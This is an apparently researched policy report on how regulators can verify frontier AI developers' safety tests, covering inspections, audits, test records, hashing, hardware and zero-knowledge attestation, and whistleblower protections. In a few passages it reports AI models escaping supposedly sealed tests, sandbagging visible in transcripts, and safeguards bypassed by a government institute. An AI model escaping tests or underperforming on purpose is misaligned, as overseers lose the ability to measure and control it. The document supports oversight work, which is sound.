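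Anthropic has begun to allow something like this voluntarily. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with "employee-like access" and compared them to bank supervisors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported the following month that six METR staff had received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish. But it could end the arrangement, whereas the owner of a nuclear plant cannot send inspectors away.

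### Whether officials may enter

None of the American AI laws gives an official the right to enter a developer's offices. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act rely on documents the developer publishes or submits, and on lawsuits by each state's attorney general, who can also demand records under general investigative powers. Illinois also requires an annual audit, but a private auditor carries it out.

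The EU's AI Act is only slightly stronger on this point. For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, but neither mentions entering premises. When a company builds an AI system, such as a chatbot, on its own general-purpose model, Article 75 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system, which under EU product law include unannounced inspections. But these powers do not cover the duty to test the underlying model for systemic risk.

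The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains an on-site inspection power that EU legislators could copy for AI developers. Under Article 69, Commission officials may enter the premises of a very large platform, copy its records, seal rooms, and require staff to explain its algorithms and data handling. They can bring outside experts, and the Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for refusing.

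### What experiments show about inspections and audits

The effects of inspections are hard to measure because regulators usually inspect firms they already suspect. A few experiments avoid this problem by randomly selecting which firms to inspect.

California's workplace safety agency picked some of its inspections by lottery. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous industries with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

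This is good evidence that inspections can change what companies do, but it only partly applies to AI. A safety inspector can see a missing machine guard, look up the rule it breaks and order the owner to fix it. SB 53 contains no comparable rules about testing. The researchers also had hundreds of workplaces and a steady count of injuries to compare. No one will be able to run the same experiment on AI developers, because the AI laws cover only a handful of them and aim to prevent disasters that may never have happened before.

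The clearest lesson for AI comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of 473 factories, run with the state regulator. About half kept the existing system, in which the factory picked and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

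Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Their factories also cut pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favourable report. The trial changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat measurements.

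More inspections do not always help, though. Duflo and her colleagues also doubled the rate of government inspections at a group of Gujarati factories and had the regulator choose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance barely improved. Officials had been quite good at finding the worst polluters when they used their own judgment, and the random visits mostly missed them. This is an argument for using both kinds of review for AI, since desk reviewers can spot an unusual number or a missing tier and inspectors can then spend their time on it.

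Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied where people cheat when they report on themselves. Denmark's tax authority drew a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, audited some of them thoroughly and did not audit the rest. The audited taxpayers had hidden about 0.3 per cent of the income that employers or banks also reported to the authority, but around 40 per cent of the income that only the taxpayers themselves reported. An audit also led people to declare more the following year.

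A second source of information would also be valuable for checking developers, although the 40 per cent figure for Danish taxpayers can't be used to estimate how often developers misreport. Developers report almost all of their test results themselves. One exception is GPT-5.3-Codex, which British and American government institutes tested before its release. The British institute found a way around its safeguards in about ten hours. If such institutes sent their results directly to the regulator, a developer would be taking a bigger risk by leaving an awkward result out of its summary.

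### Independence, expertise and secrecy

Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and the Gujarat trial shows how they could go wrong. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, but the developer arranges the audit, so it can choose and pay the firm. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the developer. The Digital Services Act also makes platforms pay for annual audits, but it bars auditors who sold related services to the platform in the previous year, limits them to ten consecutive years and bans fees that depend on the result. Illinois could go further and assign the auditors itself, as the Gujarat regulator did.

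An independent auditor can still find few violations if a company's framework requires little. Gallagher says Anthropic wrote a thin "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its more detailed commitments in a separate, voluntary policy. She expects that an auditor checking the thin document would probably pass the company.

METR's position shows how hard it is to be independent in such a small field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close friends at those companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

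Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR disclosed that one member of the team studying Anthropic's research had been offered a job there and declined, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could report this but couldn't make Anthropic go ahead with the check. METR's criticism of Anthropic in October suggests that Gyges is too dismissive of what METR can find out, though he is right that it has no power to act on what it finds.

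Government inspectors might lack the expertise to use their powers. Few people know how to test these models, and the companies want to hire them too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Since working on their report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, which illustrates the competition for this expertise.

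Secrecy is another drawback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore had to take METR's word for a good deal. A government inspector bound by confidentiality could read such material and act on it without publishing it, so a company would have less excuse to withhold it. But the inspector's notes would contain trade secrets and perhaps details of how to misuse a model, and the state would have to protect them from spies and competitors.

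Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to see things its way, a problem known as capture. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in its London office, although one federal regulator had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important information out of its reports and that the examiners had been slow to press for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent capture by rotating its resident inspectors, traditionally after at most seven years at a plant. An AI regulator could do the same, but there are so few large developers that each move would send an inspector to a direct competitor of the last company, whose secrets the inspector would still remember.

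## Records that show which model was tested and how

An inspector who arrives months after a test depends on the records the company kept. With good records, someone outside the team could load the same snapshot of the model, give it the same tasks under the same conditions and get roughly the same score. The scores will rarely match exactly, because a model's output is partly random. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that even without this randomness, results can change with the software and with how the hardware groups requests.

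### What a complete record contains

To reconstruct the test on the 40 practice servers, a regulator would need the servers, the scoring program and the following records.

| Record | What the regulator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the snapshot | Whether the score belongs to the model on sale or to an earlier version |
| System prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each task) | Whether staff told the model to avoid hacking, or to keep its answers short |
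| Tools | Whether the model lacked skill or just lacked a network scanner |
| Sampling settings (how much chance enters the choice of words) | Whether repeated attempts really differed from each other |
| Number of attempts, and how staff combined them | Whether "26 of 40" means one try per server or the best of ten |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether the model was unable to break in or refused to try |
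| Full transcripts | Why each attempt failed, and whether the scoring was right |
| Abandoned and repeated runs | Whether staff picked the most convenient of several results |
| Effort: staff hours, computing time, limits on each attempt | Whether the model ran out of time rather than ideas |
| Who ran the test and who approved it | Whom to interview, and whether they stood to gain from a release |

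Sampling settings are easy to overlook. The estimate that ten attempts per server would break about 26 servers assumed that the attempts were independent. If staff set the model's "temperature" to zero, it gives nearly the same answer every time. Ten attempts per server would then probably break about as many servers as one attempt, though the log would still accurately show ten.

Transcripts contain the model's commands and replies, so they can explain a failure. For example, the practice server may have crashed, or the model may have retrieved the hidden file in a way the scoring program missed. A transcript may also show the model finding a flaw and then not using it, which would be reason to suspect sandbagging. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken out of supposedly sealed tests only because it still had the transcripts to search.

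Staff often have good reasons to abandon a run, such as the technical problems OpenAI reported with six of its web challenges, but a reason is more convincing if staff recorded it before seeing the score.

The company also has to keep the snapshot. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. At about two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping it costs around $200 a year. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford to store even a model ten times larger, but protecting another copy from theft is a greater burden.

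### What developers must keep by law

California requires developers to keep very few of these records. SB 53's only retention rule requires them to keep redacted passages for five years, so a developer that publishes a short summary without redactions can comply without keeping any other records. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the violations that carry a penalty, and failure to keep records is not among them. But a developer that promises in its framework to keep its logs would be in breach if it deleted them.

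An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million.

On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that replaced this version (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, keeps only the five-year duty for redacted information. The state could recover some of what it gave up, because the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting requirements (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).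 If the department required developers to report their settings and numbers of attempts, it would have its own copy of that information.

European law is more demanding. The technical documentation for a model with systemic risk must describe in detail the evaluation strategies and results, and any adversarial testing. The AI Act sets no retention period for the provider, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there who keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years.

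A description of an evaluation does not give the full record that a transcript does. Under the code, signatories should give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. If the model succeeded in 40 of 400 attempts at the practice servers, five random transcripts would include no successful attempt about 59 per cent of the time.

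### Lessons from drug laboratories and company accounts

The FDA wrote much stricter rules for laboratories after inspecting Industrial Bio-Test and others. Its good laboratory practice regulations, in force since June 1979, cover the animal and laboratory safety studies that companies submit to get products approved. A laboratory must write a protocol before it starts a study and put one scientist in charge. Staff must record data promptly and sign and date it, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. The laboratory must archive the raw data, usually for two to five years. If it refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider the study.

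The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit, separate from the staff running the study, that keeps a master schedule of every study. The FDA could not make Industrial Bio-Test list its other studies. Such a list would be especially useful for AI, because a regulator can't ask for a run it doesn't know about. Good laboratory practice doesn't ensure that a study is well designed, since a laboratory can perfectly document one that used too few animals to detect a harm.

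In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the internal controls meant to alert them to problems. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

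California and New York do not require a similar signature on a dangerous-capability assessment. Requiring one would give a senior person a strong reason to ask about missing runs before release, but it might not make prosecution easy. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

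### How a hash protects a record

A signature on a paper notebook makes later changes hard to hide. A company can do the same for electronic files with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

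Suppose the company finishes its test on 3 March, with ten attempts per server. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened to four characters.

1. The company computes fingerprints for the model's weights (7c1e), the settings (03bd) and the 400 transcripts (e95a).
2. It puts the three fingerprints in a list, adds a long random number and computes the fingerprint of the whole list, 41f8.
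3. It sends 41f8 to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the files.
4. In October the regulator obtains the list and the files, computes the fingerprints again and compares them.

If an employee edited a transcript in June to turn a successful break-in into a failure, the fingerprint of the transcripts might change from e95a to 2d07. The employee couldn't hide this by changing the list, because the list's own fingerprint would no longer be 41f8. The random number protects the company's secrets. Without it, an outsider who had the fingerprint of a file containing only a score from 0 to 40 could discover the score by trying all 41 possibilities.

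A match proves that these exact files existed by 3 March, but not that they are genuine. Staff could have invented the transcripts on 2 March, or produced them with a weaker model than the one on the list. If the company loses the files, the regulator can't recover them from the fingerprints, but the company can't claim that it never had them.

### Registering tests in advance

Hashing also doesn't reveal test runs that the company withheld. If a company ran the test twice, scored 4 and 26, timestamped both runs and handed over only the run that scored 4, every fingerprint would still match.

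To prevent this, a regulator could make developers register each test before running it. The developer would file the snapshot's fingerprint, the tasks, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. For every registered test, it would have to report a result or explain in writing why there is none. It could still change a plan when something broke, but it would have to date and explain the change.

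There is some evidence from medicine that registration works. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when registration became compulsory for such trials, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Afterwards only 2 of 25 did. Other research practices may have changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it did make it harder for researchers to choose their main measure after seeing the results.

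Registration doesn't improve a weak test plan, and a dishonest developer could run the test privately first, see the 26, and then register a weaker version. Automatic logs would make the private run riskier. If the company's systems logged every job that loaded the snapshot, and the company timestamped the log each day, an inspector could look for runs that match no registered test. Staff could still use an unlogged copy of the weights, but more people would probably have to know about it.

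### Attestation by secure hardware

An attestation ties a result to a particular model more firmly than a timestamp does. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator can't read. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The environment computes fingerprints of both, runs the test and produces a signed statement linking the fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log.

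The auditor and the developer don't see each other's secrets, so the auditor could use test questions that the developer has never seen and could not have trained its model to fail. The same kind of hardware can later sign replies sent to customers to show that they came from the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit. The model ran on ordinary processors because the secure environment did not support graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a GPU. The researchers report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares ordinary processors with the GPU and leaves out the secure environment. Based on their prices, the overhead is about 48 times when the secure environment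 is included. They expect secure GPUs to reduce it to about five times.

If each of the 400 hacking attempts used 100,000 tokens, processing them all on the prototype would cost about $2,300 and take a single machine more than eight months. A company could finish sooner by dividing the work among many machines. Testing the largest models is a harder problem because they need many GPUs working together, and the secure hardware the researchers considered did not support that.

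The parties must also trust the hardware's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments, and an attacker who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge statements. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that attestation requires particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some leading developers use.

### Attestation by zero-knowledge proof

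A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a model with specific weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. It relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights once and attaches a proof to each reply, which anyone can check.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to testing. The developer proves that the model's weights produced each test answer and publishes the proofs with the score. An auditor can later pick any reply from the live service and challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. In 2024 this was practical only for small models, such as ones that recognise handwritten digits or imitate GPT-2.

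Proofs soon became possible for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one proof with zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one GPU.

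*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and can be checked by an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds.

| System | Model | Cost compared with normal running | What one attestation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (secure hardware) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price | A whole test and its score |
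| FlashProve (zero-knowledge) | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | By default, one token following a 1,024-token window |
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time | A whole reply, tested up to 16,384 tokens |

Solberg, who built Sable, points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable fixes both problems, but each proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and after about 20,000 proofs an outsider could work out the weights of a secret model. A long hacking attempt could easily produce more text than either system has handled.

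Both systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour slightly. Sable's version of one model matched the original's most likely next token at 86 per cent of positions. A developer would therefore have to show that the converted model was as capable as the one it sells. Song's system avoids the conversion by checking a random sample of the original computation. At the system's default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. Song's fullest test was on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

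A regulator could demand proofs for only a random sample of transcripts, chosen after the company had timestamped all of them. If 5 per cent of the transcripts were fake, 60 random checks would catch at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. The proofs would show that the model produced those transcripts, but not whether staff had tried hard enough when testing it.

### Checking whether customers get the tested model

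In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users soon noticed that the leaderboard model wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis, unlike the model they could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

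Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and it denied training its models on test questions. But few readers would have guessed how much the two versions differed. Shivalika Singh and colleagues later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. The public score therefore came from a different model than the one released, and it was selected from many results. A published fingerprint of the tested weights would have exposed the difference in models at once, and a register of tests would have exposed the selection.

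Users could spot the difference because the style had changed so much. Statistical tests can find subtler changes. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin described a method that sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to a commercial service, collects several replies from each and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. They set the test to raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of honest services. With about ten replies per prompt, it detected a typical altered model 77 per cent of the time.

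Researchers checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different results from Meta's published weights. If all 31 had been running those weights unchanged, only one or two should have failed the check by chance. A provider may have failed because it compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software, so a failure doesn't prove deception.

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If a provider diverts 1 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, a sample of 250 replies will contain only two or three from that model. More precise methods compare traces of the model's internal calculations, but Song notes that the checker needs the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random seed. Customers of a closed model have none of these, although a regulator might be able to demand them.

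Developers often test a model for dangerous capabilities with its safeguards off and sell it with them on, so replies from the test and the public service will differ even if the weights are identical. For a fair comparison, the developer could also run the tested snapshot on the day of the test with the public safeguards and system prompt, and give the regulator a few thousand timestamped replies to compare with those from the public service. If the two sets differed, the developer would have to explain what it had changed since the test.

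## Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Logs and fingerprints are most useful to a regulator who already knows which test to ask about, and often only an employee can tell them which one. If staff skipped a planned test, no transcript of it exists. If a manager cut the attempts on the 40 practice servers from ten to one because the release was a week away, the log would show one attempt but not the reason. If the company ran the test twice and published the lower score, somebody on the team probably saw both scores.

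### From a tip to a subpoena

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer saw scores of 4 and 26 in March, then read in the system card that the model broke into 4 servers. The engineer would probably raise the discrepancy inside the company first. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports. Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw), the company must update the person every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

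The company might then publish the missing run, show the engineer that a server fault had spoiled it, or do nothing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives, months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing, to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and that the executives ignored them.

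An internal report can expose the whistleblower even if it is anonymous. If only three people saw both scores, the company can easily guess who wrote it, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from finding out. Reporting internally also alerts anyone who might want to delete the logs.

The engineer can instead go to California's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The hotline's staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, though the law requires less confidentiality after that. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, criticises the lack of confidentiality in the state's outside channels, which is a little too harsh given the protection during the initial review.

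A tip is one person's account, so investigators need to corroborate it. A good tip gives them the date of a test run, the name of the model snapshot and where the company stores the transcripts. They can compare these details with the system card, talk to a second employee and then subpoena the specific files. Without the tip, they might ask for "all cyber evaluations", receive thousands of files and never notice that the run was missing. If the company no longer has the files, the case depends on what witnesses remember.

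### Who may report what in California

Section 1107.1 protects "covered employees", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger. The report may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to look into the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, so someone who makes an honest mistake is still protected.

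An older provision, section 1102.5, protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of the law to a government agency or to a suitable person at work. That protection now covers reports of SB 53 violations. As LawAI points out, it therefore protects any employee, whatever their job, who reports what they reasonably believe is a misleading statement by the company about its framework.

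The two provisions differ most when testing was weak but broke no rule. If the company promised only "appropriate testing" in its framework and staff made one attempt per server, there may be no violation to report. In that case, only covered employees are protected, and only if they reasonably believe the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The engineer who ran the test is almost certainly covered. It is less clear which other staff are. A court could include everyone in information security, since the theft of a model's weights is one kind of critical safety incident, or it could include only the safety team.

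Neither provision covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Early drafts of SB 53 covered them, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated two weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. An outside evaluator who saw the score of 26 would have no claim under either provision if the developer ended the contract in retaliation.

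An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the firing or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can temporarily block the punishment if there is reasonable cause to think the developer broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million.

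### The dispute over California's limits

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the catastrophic-risk threshold will deter people with reasonable concerns. An employee can rarely calculate whether a flaw could kill more than 50 people. A danger that might kill hundreds in separate incidents may not qualify. Luskin also objects that section 1107.1 does not spell out back pay or damages, and lets companies send disputes to private arbitration.

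SB 53 also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. Employees still do so, and Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

Some of the criticism overstates the limits on protection. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the late amendments, wrote that employees are protected only if a problem has already caused injury or death or points to a future catastrophe. Injury and death are part of the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines which jobs are covered, not what employees in those jobs may report. The article also describes most staff as excluded, although section 1102.5 protects them when they report a violation.

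Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the law against companies and endanger their trade secrets. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, called the protections a "layoff shield" and predicted that an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and freeze the decision for months. The statute lets a company discipline someone for unrelated conduct while a court order is in force, but the company may have to argue in court that the conduct was unrelated.

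Protecting trade secrets is not a convincing reason to exclude contractors, because they already see the secrets and the law exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests.

### New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress

New York relies on its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, and employees in Illinois can use that state's Whistleblower Act. Both cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, without a threshold of 50 victims. But most leading American developers are headquartered in California, so these laws may protect relatively few of the people who run the tests.

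| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Court orders, lawyers' fees, burden of proof on the developer |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any law | Damages, court orders, fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
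| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | Set by national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific danger to safety, health or national security | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

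New York usually expects employees to try to tell their employer before going to the authorities, with exceptions such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Because Article 55 of the Act requires state-of-the-art testing, a European insider can report a weak test as a breach without estimating how many people it might endanger. The AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials send follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce the directive's protections against an American employer.

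U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 and sent it to committee. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A separate draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), has its own section on retaliation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that needed Congress's attention.

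Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but identify several gaps. The bill covers violations of federal law only, so an employee who reported a breach of California's SB 53 would also have to show a substantial danger. Even then, the bill protects the report only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, and a company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. The bill also leaves out staff of independent organisations that test a developer's models.

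### Confidentiality agreements and equity

An employee may have promised never to reveal company information, but SB 53 forbids developers to use a contract to prevent the reports it protects. The law firm Skadden advised companies to check their agreements. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues call the new protections "robust" in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. A 2016 federal law also gives people, including contractors, immunity from trade-secret claims if they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. That law does not stop a company from ending a contractor's contract, and it may not apply if the report is about a test that was weak but legal.

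The threat of losing equity can keep employees quiet more effectively than a contract can. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 contains no rule against companies taking back equity from people who speak out. A court might well treat cancelling someone's shares as retaliation, but Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled. They also point out that an employee on a work visa who loses their job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

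Retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company, saying it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

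### What fraud research shows about tips and rewards

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they attributed 17 per cent of detections to employees, 10 per cent to auditors and 7 per cent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said that they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their responsibilities change significantly as a result of exposing the fraud.

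Tips played a larger role in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, which its members had investigated in 138 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, about three times as many as internal audits did, and more than half of the tips came from employees. But most of the cases involved people stealing from or otherwise cheating their own employer, who would want to know. A developer that hides a high score benefits from the deception, so the study of corporate fraud is probably the better guide. Both samples also leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

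Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The government pays many health care bills, so employees there can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, as Ranbaxy's whistleblower did. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared False Claims Act cases as court rulings made rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If people had been filing weak claims for money, that share should have fallen.

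SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. They might get one under the False Claims Act if a developer lied about its tests to win a government contract, or from the SEC for a tip that a developer had deceived investors.

### How many people need to know

If each of *n* informed people independently reports a misleading test with probability *p*, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one report is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

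| People who know | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |

Nobody has measured *p* at AI developers, so these values are illustrative. If *p* is 5 per cent, a secret known to 100 people will almost certainly come out, while one known to ten probably won't.

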